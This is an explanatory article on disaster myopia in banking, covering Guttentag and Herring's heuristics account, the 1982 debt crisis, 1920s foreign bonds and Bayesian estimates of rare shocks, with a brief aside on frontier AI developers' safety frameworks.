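# Disaster myopia and the loosening of lending standards in banking booms

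## Loans, rare losses and lending standards

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events that cause very large losses. Economists use the term mainly for banks. During long calm periods, banks often lend to weaker borrowers and on easier terms, and then many of the loans fail together. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, used the idea to explain why the largest international banks had lent so much to a handful of countries that then struggled to pay. Economists still dispute whether bankers in a boom misjudge the danger or recognize it and lend anyway.

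### Spread, capital and leverage

A bank borrows much of its money from depositors, who can often withdraw it at any time, and much of its lending is in mortgages and business loans that last for years. It charges borrowers a higher interest rate than it pays for its own funds. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), describes this gap, called the spread, as the source of a traditional bank's profit, along with some fees.

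Banks earn a thin spread between the interest they receive and the interest they pay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and publishes their combined results. Its *Quarterly Banking Profile First Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the industry's net interest margin, which is interest earned less interest paid as a share of interest-earning assets, at 3.31 percent. The margin was 3.32 percent in the following quarter (FDIC, 2026). A bank has to pay its staff, cover bad loans and leave something for its shareholders out of that margin and its fees.

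The shareholders' stake, called the bank's capital, is the money they put in plus past profits the bank did not pay out. Capital is a source of funds, like deposits, and the bank has already lent it out with the rest. Farag and colleagues therefore warn against the common description of banks as "holding" capital, which suggests money kept in a vault for emergencies. Unlike with deposits, the bank never has to repay capital. When a loan fails, the bank's assets shrink but its debts do not, so the whole loss comes out of capital.

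Suppose a bank has made $100 million of loans, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the bank still has $95 million of loans against the $92 million it owes. Its shareholders have lost more than half their money, but the depositors are safe and the bank stays in business. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bank has $90 million of loans against $92 million of debts, so it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. A bank with $15 million of capital would have survived the same loss. In practice, a bank may fail before its losses exceed its capital, because depositors who doubt its capital have a reason to withdraw their money before others do.

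A bank's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its capital, which is 12.5 to 1 for this bank. Regulators usually use the inverse, capital divided by assets, and call it the leverage ratio, so a low leverage ratio means high leverage. This bank's leverage ratio is 8 percent. According to the FDIC, equity at American banks was 10.28 percent of assets at the end of 2025.

Leverage attracts shareholders because it raises the return on their capital when loans do well. If two banks each earn a profit of 1 on 100 of loans, the one with capital of 10 returns 10 percent and the one with capital of 5 returns 20 percent. A loss of 6 would take most of the first bank's capital and make the second insolvent, but in a good year only the difference in returns is visible.

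### What lending standards are and how they loosen

Lending standards are the conditions a borrower must meet to get a loan. For mortgages, the best-known example is the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan divided by the value of the house that secures it. On a house worth $200,000, a bank that caps the ratio at 80 percent will lend $160,000, and a bank that caps it at 95 percent will lend $190,000. If the price of the house then falls by 15 percent, to $170,000, and the borrower stops paying, the stricter bank can sell the house and recover its money (ignoring the costs of the sale), while the looser bank loses $20,000. If the price had risen instead, neither bank would have lost anything. So a bank can loosen this standard for years without it showing in its losses, as long as house prices keep rising.

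Lending standards also cover proof of income. A strict lender requires payslips or tax returns, while a loose one accepts the applicant's word. American rules dating from 2013 exclude several kinds of loose lending from the definition of a "qualified mortgage". According to the notes to the Federal Reserve's *July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026), the definition excludes loans made without documents, interest-only loans, loans on which the debt grows over time, and loans that run for more than thirty years.

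Loans to companies often come with covenants, which are promises in the loan contract, such as to send the bank accounts every quarter or not to borrow beyond some multiple of earnings. If the company breaks a covenant, the bank can usually renegotiate the loan while the company still has something left to pay with. A bank that gives up covenants may not learn of the trouble until the company misses a payment.

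Central banks that survey lenders define "standards" more narrowly. In the glossary to the European Central Bank's *Bank lending survey for the euro area*, credit standards are a bank's internal criteria for approving loans, set before any negotiation with a borrower. Collateral, covenants and the spread agreed with a particular borrower count as "terms and conditions". The distinction is useful for a questionnaire, but a bank can take on more danger by either route, and the broader sense of lending standards covers the approval rules together with the collateral and covenants in the contract. Standards can also loosen without a change in any written rule, as probably happens when a bank doubles its lending with the same overworked staff. In *Bank Credit Cycles*, Gorton and He (2005) admit that it is not exactly clear from outside a bank what the term means, but note that it can include the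 bank's scoring models, its lending culture, and the number and experience of its loan officers.

Lending standards change, seemingly more readily than interest rates. Gorton and He describe loan rates as sticky. They cite Asea and Blomberg, who studied a large set of American bank loans from 1977 to 1993 and found that banks shifted systematically between tight and lax standards over the business cycle. They also cite Lown and Morgan, who found that a sharp rise in the share of banks reporting tighter standards came before every recession in their data except the one in 1982.

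It is harder to say why a bank loosens its standards. The ECB distinguishes a bank's perception of risk (how dangerous it believes its loans to be) from its risk tolerance (how much danger it is willing to accept), and notes that the two can move in different directions. A bank that wrongly believes house prices cannot fall may write the same mortgages as one that knows they can but wants the business. In its July 2026 survey, the Federal Reserve asked banks that had eased standards or terms on business loans why they had done so. They most often cited more aggressive competition from other lenders. Smaller but still sizeable shares cited a higher tolerance for risk and a better or less uncertain economic outlook. These answers help only a little because they are the banks' own accounts, and a bank that had misjudged the danger would presumably report a better outlook in good faith.

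### Ordinary losses and shocks

Every bank expects some of its borrowers to default and sets its interest rates to cover the expected losses. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects 5 of them to pay nothing back. To recover its £100 from the other 95, the bank must collect about £1.053 from each, an interest rate of roughly 5.3 percent before any profit or running costs.

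It can do so because such losses recur and can be counted. Across American banks, net charge-offs (loans written off as lost, minus whatever the banks later recover) ran at an annual rate of 0.59 percent of loans in the first quarter of 2026. The FDIC figures imply rates of 0.63 percent for the previous quarter and 0.67 percent for a year earlier. The rate rises in a recession, sometimes steeply, but a bank with a few decades of records can estimate its range reasonably well.

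A shock is a very rare event that causes very large losses. Guttentag and Herring give the default of a major category of borrowers and a run by depositors as examples. Their history of foreign bonds sold in the United States shows how little people can learn about a shock from the record of ordinary years. Investors bought about eight hundred issues during the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1930 there was no major default, and only two of the issues had any interruption in payments. By 1937, 84 percent of the bonds issued in the 1920s were in some degree of default.

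Something similar happened to bank loans half a century later. From 1971 to 1980 Citibank's losses averaged 0.29 percent on its foreign loans and 0.70 percent on its domestic ones, so foreign lending looked safer. In August 1982 an international debt crisis broke out. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their entire equity to just five countries in difficulty: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia. The banks could have absorbed the same default rate across thousands of unrelated borrowers, but here it threatened their survival because so many of their borrowers could fail at the same time for the same reason.

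The money banks set aside for bad loans gives little protection against a shock. Guttentag and Herring observed that banks in the 1980s based their loss reserves on losses that had already happened, were about to happen, or recurred regularly enough to predict. They usually reserved nothing for low-probability events, which were unlikely to fall within the current accounting period, and tax law discouraged such reserves. Accounting rules have since become more forward-looking, but a reserve based on expected losses will still be too small if the bank underestimates them, and capital then has to absorb the rest.

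### Risk and uncertainty

A bank can't estimate the chance of a shock as simply as it estimates the chance of ordinary defaults. To explain why, Guttentag and Herring use a distinction that they trace to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Let *p* be the probability of some event. Under pure risk, people know *p* with complete confidence, while under pure uncertainty they know nothing about it. (Finance textbooks often use "risk" to mean the spread of possible outcomes around the average instead.) Most real situations lie in between, where people have some evidence about *p* and more or less confidence in their estimate.

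A situation moves towards risk when people understand the mechanism behind it or have a long record from stable conditions. Someone who understands how a fair coin works knows that the chance of heads is one half without watching it land a thousand times. A long record can make even a rare event a matter of risk. A river may flood its plain only once in twenty-five years, but if the land and the climate are stable, several centuries of records will give a good estimate of the chance of a flood.

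The probability of an economic shock is hard to estimate because nobody understands the mechanism behind a banking crisis as well as that of a coin toss, and because the economy changes between crises. A banker in the 1970s who wanted to learn from the last wave of defaults by countries had to go back four decades, before the International Monetary Fund existed, and could easily decide, perhaps rightly, that the old cases no longer applied. More research can narrow the uncertainty, and Guttentag and Herring regard this as the main purpose of risk analysis in financial firms, but much of the uncertainty about shocks is likely to remain.

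Bank regulators make some allowance for this through the leverage ratio. Their main capital rules weight each asset by its apparent risk and require less capital for assets that appear safe. If everyone underestimates a danger, the weights may well be too low. The leverage ratio ignores the weights and compares capital with a bank's total exposures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) defends it as a guard against errors and uncertainties in measuring risk. The British minimum was 3.25 percent in July 2026, when the Bank proposed lowering it to 3 percent and adding a small buffer.

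The simplified bank above, with 100 of loans and 8 of capital, now also faces a 2 percent chance each year of a shock that destroys 30 of the loans, for instance because a whole class of borrowers defaults at once. The chance is the same every year, however long the calm has lasted. In all other years the bank suffers only ordinary losses, which its spread covers and which the example leaves out. A loss of 30 percent of all loans is severe, and the numbers are round for convenience, but what matters is that the shock is several times larger than the capital and comes on average once in fifty years, which is longer than a banker's career.

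The example stipulates the 2 percent, but the bank's managers do not know it. They have a run of years in which nothing happened to go on, and perhaps some stories from older colleagues. Their rivals' prices also limit what they can charge for a danger that nobody has seen lately.

The argument about banks may also apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they too compete with one another while facing the possibility of rare and very large harms. A safety framework is a set of rules, published by a frontier developer, that specifies the safeguards it must have in place if a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

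## Disaster myopia as Guttentag and Herring defined it

Banks make their worst loans in the best of times, even though no loan officer sets out to make a bad loan. In *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, which began as remarks at a 2017 conference in Madrid, Herring explains this by supposing that lenders' estimates of the chance of default gradually fall while things go well, so loan officers in a boom sincerely underestimate the risk.

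Guttentag and Herring introduced the idea in a 1984 article, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*, to explain why a financial system tends to become more vulnerable to shocks during long periods without any. In the 1986 essay they applied the argument to international banks. They trace the tendency to underestimate shocks to two mental shortcuts, or heuristics.

### How the estimate falls to zero

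People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But recall also depends on things that have little to do with probability, such as how long ago the last example occurred. A banker who lived through a wave of defaults last year can picture another more easily than one who has only read about such a wave, even if the danger is the same.

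The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the heuristic. Guttentag and Herring relied on ten of the psychologists' controlled experiments, with 1,500 subjects, in which people tended to judge probability by ease of recall even when it could be determined objectively. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the results applied equally to very rare events, for which there is no tally of past cases. Guttentag and Herring also cited a survey by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues of 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas. Kunreuther's team concluded in 1978 that the availability bias affected the homeowners' insurance decisions.

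Under the threshold heuristic, people treat a probability below some low level as zero. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who saw attention as a scarce resource that people must ration. Someone who tried to consider every unlikely catastrophe, from a meteor strike to a nuclear war, would never finish listing them. Herring therefore regards the heuristic as crucial for rational decisions. In 1977, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed that it also helps explain why people refuse insurance against unlikely disasters, and Kunreuther's team found support for this idea among the same 3,000 homeowners.

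The surveys of homeowners are decent evidence that the habit exists, but they don't show that it persists in banks, which pay people to think about risk. A family decides about flood insurance only a few times in its life and has no research department. Guttentag and Herring spend much of their essay arguing that the habit persists in banks too.

The two heuristics do more harm together than either would alone. A lender using only the availability heuristic would underestimate a danger but still charge something for it, and one using only the threshold heuristic would ignore dangers that really are remote. When both operate, a lender can end up ignoring a danger that deserves attention merely because time has passed.

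Herring illustrates disaster myopia with a chart. The true probability of a disaster, which nobody can observe, is a flat line. The lenders' estimate of it slopes downwards as the last disaster recedes into the past, and when the estimate reaches a certain threshold, they act as if it were zero.

The simplified bank from the previous section gives a numerical example of the chart. It has a 2 percent chance each year of losing 30 of its 100 of loans, which is an expected loss of 0.6 a year, so it has to earn an extra 0.6 percentage points on its loans to cover the shock in the long run. This extra interest is the shock premium. The managers always charge what they believe is the right price. If they put the chance at 1 percent after fifteen quiet years, they will ask for a premium of only 0.3 points. If their estimate later falls below their threshold, they will ask for no premium.

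Lenders will also see less reason to limit their loans to borrowers who might all fail together. Suppose the bank had started with only 6 of its loans in the vulnerable group, against capital of 8. It would have survived even if all those borrowers had defaulted. If it lets the 6 grow to 30 during the calm, the same event causes losses of almost four times its capital, although the event is no more likely than before. The bank may also let its capital shrink because it sees no particular threat that the capital protects against. Guttentag and Herring call a bank's exposure to insolvency excessive when it results from policies based on an underestimate of the probability of a shock. If most banks behave this way, the whole financial system becomes more fragile the longer the calm lasts.

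Losses would normally correct such a mistake. A bank that misjudges consumer loans finds out within a year or two, because some consumers default all the time, but one that ignores a shock that comes once in fifty years can prosper for decades. Competition may drive its more careful rivals out of the market before the shock comes. Economists also cannot assume that lenders get the probability right on average. Guttentag and Herring cite Robert Lucas, one of the economists most associated with that assumption, who observed that it does not apply under uncertainty.

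After a shock, the availability heuristic leads lenders to overestimate the probability of another disaster, where before they underestimated it, because they can now picture one easily. In Herring's account, they raise their premiums sharply and refuse some borrowers altogether, which deepens the slump. If calm returns, their estimate begins to fall again. Thakor (2015), in *Lending Booms, Smart Bankers, and Financial Crises*, later built a formal theory on the same heuristic, in which a long run of bank profits leads banks, their investors and their regulators to make the same error.

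Guttentag and Herring conceded that nobody can prove that the bias exists, even after a shock, because nobody knows the shock's true probability. They looked instead for symptoms of the bias and for conditions that encourage it, and found both in the international lending of the 1970s.

### Lending to developing countries before August 1982

During the 1970s, major banks in all the industrialized countries greatly expanded their lending across borders. Most of these loans carried a risk that domestic loans do not. A Brazilian manufacturer with a debt in dollars has to earn enough in local currency and then exchange it for dollars. If the government runs short of dollars because it has mismanaged the economy, or blocks the exchange for political reasons, even a profitable firm will miss its payments. Guttentag and Herring call a marked decline in foreign borrowers' ability or willingness to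 make this exchange a transfer shock. Such a shock can stop payments from every borrower in a country at once.

American law largely did not account for this link. A national bank could lend any one borrower up to 10 percent of its capital until 1982, and somewhat more afterwards. But regulators counted each borrower in a foreign country separately if it had its own means of repayment in local currency and used the loan for its own business. A bank could therefore stay within the limit for every Mexican borrower and still have a large part of its capital at risk in Mexico.

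In December 1982, four months after the debt crisis broke out, nine large American banks had combined capital of about $29 billion. Their claims on Brazil came to 48.8 percent of that capital and their claims on Mexico to 45.2 percent, so they would have lost 94 percent of their capital if both countries had repudiated all these debts. These percentages understate the danger to shareholders, because the measure of capital included loan-loss provisions and some long-term debt as well as equity. Three of the ten largest American banks had lent more than twice their equity to the five countries in difficulty.

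The same nine banks had even larger claims on Japan (73.3 percent of capital) and Britain (55.2 percent), so a large exposure does not by itself show bad judgment. What the banks thought could go wrong and how hard they had tried to find out matter more.

Banks had good reasons to like foreign lending. In a 1982 survey by the Group of 30, a private body that studies international finance, two banks in three said lending abroad was more profitable than lending at home. It also seemed safer. In a 1981 article, Jack Guenther, a senior vice president of Citibank, reported that the bank had a lower loss rate on foreign loans than on domestic ones. The *ABA Banking Journal* had asked whether a global debt crisis was looming, and Guenther answered no. The loss rates may well have been accurate, but they covered a decade without a major transfer shock, so they contained almost no information about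 what one would cost.

Once a bank had set up offices and contacts in a country, further loans there cost little to arrange, which encouraged it to concentrate its lending. The demand for loans was concentrated too. In early 1982 a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring two lists of countries. Its highest lending quotas were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland, while its largest actual exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. Only Canada appeared on both lists. Guttentag and Herring attribute the mismatch to borrowers' needs. A country borrows abroad, on balance, when it runs a current-account deficit, which roughly means that it spends more abroad than it earns there, and the countries a bank would most like to lend to may not need the money.

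This example fits disaster myopia imperfectly. The quotas suggest that somebody at the Japanese bank had ranked countries by how safe they looked, but the loans went elsewhere. The bank may have underestimated the danger in Mexico, but it does not seem to have thought Mexico was as safe as Switzerland.

### The pattern in earlier foreign lending

Lenders had made similar mistakes for centuries. In the fourteenth century three great Florentine banks, the Bardi, the Peruzzi and the Acciajoli, failed after Edward III of England defaulted. The Medici knew how dangerous it was to lend to rulers and strictly prohibited it in the agreements that set up their subsidiaries, but then they began to make exceptions. By the late fifteenth century they had lent heavily to Charles the Bold and Edward IV, whose defaults contributed to the decline of the Medici bank.

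Part of the trouble was that most rulers took care to repay while their debts were small, often with new loans. Each repayment encouraged the bank to expect the next one, but as the debt grew, so did the ruler's temptation to default. The Fugger bank lent to the Spanish Habsburgs in this way and eventually lost most of what it had earned in a hundred years.

Better numbers exist for the foreign bonds that Americans bought in the 1920s. Mintz (1951), in *Deterioration in the Quality of Foreign Bonds Issued in the United States*, sorted them by year of issue, whereas earlier writers had looked mainly at when they defaulted and which borrowers were responsible. Of the 1920 issues, 6 percent went to borrowers who defaulted in the 1930s, compared with 63 percent of the 1928 issues. The share was 18 percent for 1920 to 1924 as a whole and 50 percent for 1925 to 1929.

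These results cast doubt on the default rate of 84 percent by 1937, for which Guttentag and Herring cite the same book. If the share was 18 percent in the first half of the decade and 50 percent in the second, the share for the whole decade must be between 18 and 50 percent. Mintz also quotes an investigation which found that borrowers were still paying full interest on almost two-thirds of the foreign bonds outstanding in December 1935. The 84 percent figure is probably either a mistake or a measure of something narrower.

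The lower default rate makes the episode more useful as evidence. If nearly all the bonds had failed, the Great Depression would be enough to explain the failures. But the shortage of dollars in the 1930s affected those who had borrowed in 1920 as much as those who had borrowed in 1928, so, as Mintz argued, it cannot explain the difference between them. The later loans were already worse when investors made them. The true difference in quality may have been even larger, since some of the sound early loans failed only because the same country later borrowed too much.

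Investors at the time had almost no sign of this. In *The Default Index*, a chapter of the same book, Mintz (1951) identified only two defaults in the period, both on bonds issued by Brazilian states. These states kept paying interest until 1929 or later and had fallen behind only on their sinking funds, the money they were supposed to set aside to repay the principal.

The quality of lending fell while the calm lasted, as the hypothesis predicts. But the default rates can't show what investors believed. Some may have known they were buying weaker bonds and thought the interest was worth the risk.

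### Why the banks knew so little

Information can at least partly correct disaster myopia, because a bank that studies a danger may find evidence against its optimism. But studies cost money, and Guttentag and Herring argue that the conditions that encourage the bias also make banks less willing to pay for them.

In the 1970s banks routinely lent to countries without adequate data on how much those countries already owed. Figures on foreign currency reserves and the balance of payments arrived late. Banks seem to have been especially poor at judging whether several large borrowers might get into trouble at once, the possibility that threatened the banks' survival. Guttentag and Herring treat this ignorance as a symptom of disaster myopia. A lender that took the danger seriously would at least have wanted to know how much its borrower owed everyone else.

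The banks did protect themselves against rising interest rates, a danger they understood well. They reset the rate on most international loans every three to six months, so that borrowers would pay the difference if market rates rose. Rates then became much more volatile, while the debts kept growing. When the borrowers could no longer absorb the increases, the risk fell back on the banks as a transfer shock.

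Guttentag and Herring cite work by the economist Sebastian Edwards on five Latin American borrowers between 1976 and 1980. Edwards used the spreads on their loans, meaning the interest they paid above the market rate, to infer how likely lenders thought a default was. The implied probability rose significantly for Venezuela, rose slightly for Brazil, and fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. Guttentag and Herring think the true probability was, if anything, rising over those years. All five countries had trouble with their payments in the 1980s.

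This is the essay's closest thing to a measure of what lenders believed, but it assumes that they charged for the danger they saw. Guttentag and Herring think that competition from new lenders helped push spreads down. A worried bank might therefore have accepted a low spread to keep its customers, and under Edwards's method it would have appeared unworried.

The most influential people in the banks had the least reason to look for bad news. Loan officers generated profits that appeared in the current year's accounts, and a consultant told Guttentag and Herring that most large American banks tied executives' incentive pay to annual performance. Staff responsible for limiting exposure had no comparable results to show, and they lost influence as lending grew. A loan officer could also expect to be in another job, perhaps at another bank, before any trouble arose.

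Expectations of a government rescue had a similar effect. If the state will absorb part of a loss, a bank has less reason to find out how likely the loss is. Guttentag and Herring add that pay and rescues can lead to excessive exposure even when everyone estimates the probability of loss correctly. In their account these conditions encourage disaster myopia, but finding them at a bank does not prove that the bias is present.

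### Revocable commitments

Senior managers also had their own reason not to worry. They expected to get out of their positions in time. Guttentag and Herring call this the policy of revocable commitments, under which a bank takes only positions it believes it can reverse at short notice. In lending to countries, this mainly meant making short-term loans. Citibank told shareholders in its 1981 annual report that shorter maturities reduced country risk because they let the bank adjust its exposure as political or economic conditions changed.

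If this works, a bank only needs to see trouble coming a few months ahead and does not need to know the chance of a crisis over the next ten years. The policy therefore weakens the bank's motive to gather the information that might counter disaster myopia.

Short loans can protect a bank only if most other banks keep renewing theirs. Suppose a country owes 10 to each of ten banks, all due within the year, and has 15 in spare foreign currency. In normal times it repays each loan by taking out a new one. If one bank declines to renew, the country can repay it from the spare currency. If a second bank does the same, only 5 is left to pay it. If all ten decline, they can get back only 15 of the 100 they are owed, and the country will have to stop paying. The banks must then wait past the due dates until it can pay the rest.

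The first bank can leave safely only while the others have not noticed the danger. If it is right about the danger, the others will probably notice soon, and its departure may alert them. Guttentag and Herring expected that if well-informed banks tried to pass their exposure on to others, they would most likely cause a crisis of confidence in the country. Even if every bank had a contract that let it leave within months, the banks as a group had made a long-term loan.

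Banks followed the same policy when they lent to each other. In March 1984 Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, funded 82.5 percent of its long-term assets with money that lenders could withdraw quickly. Sixty-six other banks had exposures to Continental larger than their own capital. On May 8 a rumor spread that it was about to go bankrupt, and foreign banks in particular stopped renewing their loans. Nine days later American authorities guaranteed all its creditors, but the run continued, partly because some banks doubted that the guarantee was legally secure. The Federal Reserve eventually lent Continental more than $7 billion, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had to take control of the bank.

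Guttentag and Herring discuss bank runs partly to show that their argument is more than hindsight about the debt crisis. Apart from one episode in 1974, no run had spread from bank to bank since the 1930s. Large banks had come to depend on short-term borrowing, and Continental's failure did not spread to other large banks. Guttentag and Herring thought banks were very unlikely to change this practice until a run did spread.

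### Why the warnings changed little

Guttentag and Herring were among those who saw the debt crisis coming. In May 1980 they wrote that a shock in international lending appeared to have become more likely, because several debtor countries were weakening and a few large banks held so much of their debt. In June 1981 they argued the "yes" side of the *ABA Banking Journal* debate against Guenther.

The banks kept lending. Economists at the International Monetary Fund later studied the developing countries, excluding oil exporters, that had renegotiated their bank debts between 1978 and the third quarter of 1983 or were still renegotiating them. In every one, international bank loans had grown very rapidly before the trouble started. Some borrowers were drawing on credit that banks had promised earlier, but much of the increase came from new short-term loans made just before the crisis. Some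 of this money financed capital flight, as residents who had lost confidence in their governments moved their savings abroad. They deposited part of these savings with major international banks, so these banks could have seen the warning in their own accounts.

To explain this, Guttentag and Herring use cognitive dissonance, a psychological mechanism that protects people's self-esteem when new information casts doubt on their past decisions. People may ignore the information, reject it, or change some other belief so that the decision still looks right. For example, a banker who has lent heavily to Mexico might conclude that the country's troubles are temporary. Guttentag and Herring see no reason to think bankers are more prone to this than university professors. Disaster myopia explains why a bank builds up a large exposure when there is no bad news, and cognitive dissonance explains why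 the bank does not reduce it when bad news arrives.

Guttentag and Herring also describe a less psychological reason to keep lending, which they compare to quicksand. When a large borrower is about to miss its payments, a bank may lend it more money to protect the loans already made, because an immediate loss worries the bank more than a larger one that may never come. A bank can do this while seeing the danger clearly. The rapid growth of loans before the defaults is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

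Even clear evidence of cognitive dissonance would not prove that the original loans were myopic, since well-founded decisions also go wrong. But Guttentag and Herring expect managers who have built up good sources of information and the habit of questioning their exposures to change their minds sooner.

### What credit-risk models leave out

Banks later developed statistical models to estimate their losses on loans. Herring (1999), in *Credit Risk and Financial Instability*, argued that these models worked well for frequent losses but were ill equipped for rare and severe ones, which are probably the main threat to the financial system. He agreed that the models made the pricing of loans more disciplined. They also penalized concentrated lending by assigning more economic capital to it, the capital a bank decides it needs to absorb losses beyond the expected ones, so such a model might have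 made the exposures of 1982 look expensive.

A calculation in the 2017 remarks shows why. A bank's board chooses a target credit rating, and the bank works out how much capital that rating requires. A-rated companies have historically defaulted at a rate of about 0.03 percent a year, so a bank seeking an A rating needs enough reserves and capital to cover its losses in 99.97 percent of years. If the board chose a BB rating instead, with a default rate of 1.32 percent, the bank in Herring's example would need about a third less economic capital.

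An event with a 0.03 percent chance each year happens about once in 3,300 years, and no bank has records that long. To estimate such a small probability, a bank has to make what Herring calls a heroic assumption that it knows the shape of the whole distribution of losses, including the part it has never observed.

The simplified bank would have difficulty even with its much more common shock. If the shock has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, thirty years of records have about a 55 percent chance of containing none (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). A model based only on those records would then cover only the bank's ordinary losses. Its designers can add a shock by hand, but they then have to estimate its likelihood, and they may rely on the same heuristics as everyone else.

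Herring argued that, in calm periods, disaster myopia is likely to affect how much economic capital banks allocate, how they price loans and which borrowers they consider creditworthy. The effect on creditworthiness can loosen lending standards without any change in the rules. Suppose a bank lends only to borrowers whose estimated chance of default is below 3 percent a year. It should reject an applicant with a 2 percent chance of failing in ordinary conditions and a further 2 percent chance of failing in a shock, because the total is 4 percent. If the bank treats the chance of a shock as zero, its estimate falls to 2 percent and the applicant qualifies.

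## When a falling estimate of risk is a mistake

A falling estimate of risk shows disaster myopia only if it falls further or faster than the evidence justifies. People who don't know the true risk should lower their estimate a little with each year that passes without a shock. The managers of the simplified bank couldn't look up the true yearly chance of a shock. Their estimate was wrong after they cut it from 2 percent to 1 percent following fifteen quiet years, but the cut alone doesn't show that they were myopic.

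### How much a calm year should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence. A person starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible answers, and multiplies each weight by how probable the evidence would be if that answer were true.

Let λ be the average number of shocks per year, so λ = 0.02 means one shock in fifty years. For numbers this small, the rate and the yearly probability are almost the same. The Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/*b* and is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* shocks in *b* years. A manager with a Gamma(1, 50) prior starts with an estimate of 1/50, or 2 percent, and holds it about as firmly as someone who has seen one shock in fifty years.

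This prior gives each value of λ a weight proportional to e^(−50λ). If the true rate is λ, the probability of T years without a shock is e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives new weights proportional to e^(−(50+T)λ), which is a Gamma(1, 50+T) distribution. After T calm years the estimate is therefore 1/(50+T). It falls from 2 percent to 1.67 percent after ten years, 1.43 percent after twenty and 1 percent after fifty.

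If the managers who reached 1 percent after fifteen years started with this prior, they got there far too soon. But they might have started with Gamma(0.3, 15), which also has an average of 2 percent but reflects much less confidence in that figure. After fifteen calm years, their estimate would then be 0.3/30, or exactly 1 percent. An outsider who sees only the falling estimate can't tell whether the managers were careless or started out unsure.

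Researchers have applied the same method to banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed computer systems, which are common enough to show how it performs. In an example from *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009), an expert expects one loss every two years and is two-thirds sure that the rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75 a year. This prior has the same weight as a record of about 3.4 losses in 6.8 years. Losses are then simulated at a true rate of 0.6 a year. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) gives the same example and adds that the bank was very lucky to have no losses in the first four years. By then the Bayesian estimate would have been about 0.32, roughly half the true rate, while dividing losses by years would have given zero. Both methods settled on the true rate only after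 twelve years. A bank with this loss rate can expect about seven losses in twelve years, but a bank facing the 2 percent shock would need about 360 years to see as many.

A Bayesian's estimate of the chance of a shock falls during calm years but does not reach zero. Guttentag and Herring write in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian behaves like someone who uses the availability heuristic, with an estimate that declines over time and at some point reaches zero. But under the Gamma(1, 50) prior, the estimate is still 0.1 percent after 950 calm years. It stays above zero under other priors too, because a run of calm years is possible whatever the shock's annual probability, and so can't rule out a probability that the manager once took seriously. For example, a manager who thinks it equally likely that the shock has a 2 percent chance each year and that modern finance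 has abolished it starts with an estimate of 1 percent. The estimate drops to 0.8 percent after twenty calm years and to about 0.5 percent after fifty.

The manager can get to zero only by rounding the estimate down, which is the threshold heuristic. Rounding down is harmless when little depends on the estimate. But for the simplified bank, rounding 1 percent down to zero means giving up a shock premium of 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the net interest margin of a typical American bank.

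Even a manager who follows Bayes' rule will usually be too optimistic after a calm spell. If the true chance of a shock is 2 percent a year, twenty years will pass without one about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). In those cases the estimate ends at 1.43 percent, and the manager asks for a shock premium of 0.43 points instead of the correct 0.6. In about 27 percent of cases one shock occurs and the estimate ends at 2/70, or 2.86 percent. In the remaining 6 percent there are more shocks and the estimate is higher still. The average over all cases is exactly 2 percent, so the method is unbiased, even though its estimate is too low about two times in three.

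Disaster myopia is harder to detect because economists often study lenders in the years before a crisis, which selects for calm periods. These lenders would tend to look too optimistic even if they had all followed Bayes' rule.

Some of the fear after a crisis is also justified. Under the Gamma(1, 50) prior, a single shock doubles the estimate, whenever it comes. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020), which uses surveys of investors, reports that they saw future disasters as more likely when a crash happened. A Bayesian's estimate would also have risen. But the surveys did not show a rise in expected returns, which is puzzling because a higher chance of disaster should raise them in models where that chance varies.

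### When the boom itself raises the risk

The calculation so far assumes that the true rate never changes. If lending grows and standards loosen during the calm, the rate may rise while the estimate falls.

Suppose the chance of a shock starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each calm year, because borrowers take on more debt. After twenty calm years, the chance has doubled to 4 percent. The manager who still assumes a constant rate estimates it at 1.43 percent and asks for a premium of 0.43 points, but the bank now needs 1.2 points. The record need not look suspicious, because even with the rising risk, there is about a 55 percent chance of twenty calm years.

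The arithmetic is the same as before, and the mistake is to assume that the underlying risk did not change during the calm years. A manager who knew that booms are dangerous would count rapid loan growth as evidence of risk and weigh it against the calm. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which rapid credit growth came before mortgage defaults, falls in economic activity and financial crises. The error can also reinforce itself, because a lower estimate of risk leads banks to lend more, and the extra lending raises the actual risk.

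A boom can also lower a bank's loss rate without making its loans safer. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, describe an effect called loan seasoning. New loans rarely go bad at once, so a fast-growing bank, whose loans are mostly new, has few visible problems. Suppose two banks make equally risky three-year loans, and 3 percent of the loans default, always in the third year. A bank that lends 100 every year has 300 outstanding and loses 3 of it, or 1 percent. A bank that doubles its lending each year has 100, 200 and 400 outstanding from the last three years and also loses 3, which is only 0.43 percent of its 700.

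### What a calm decade does to a model

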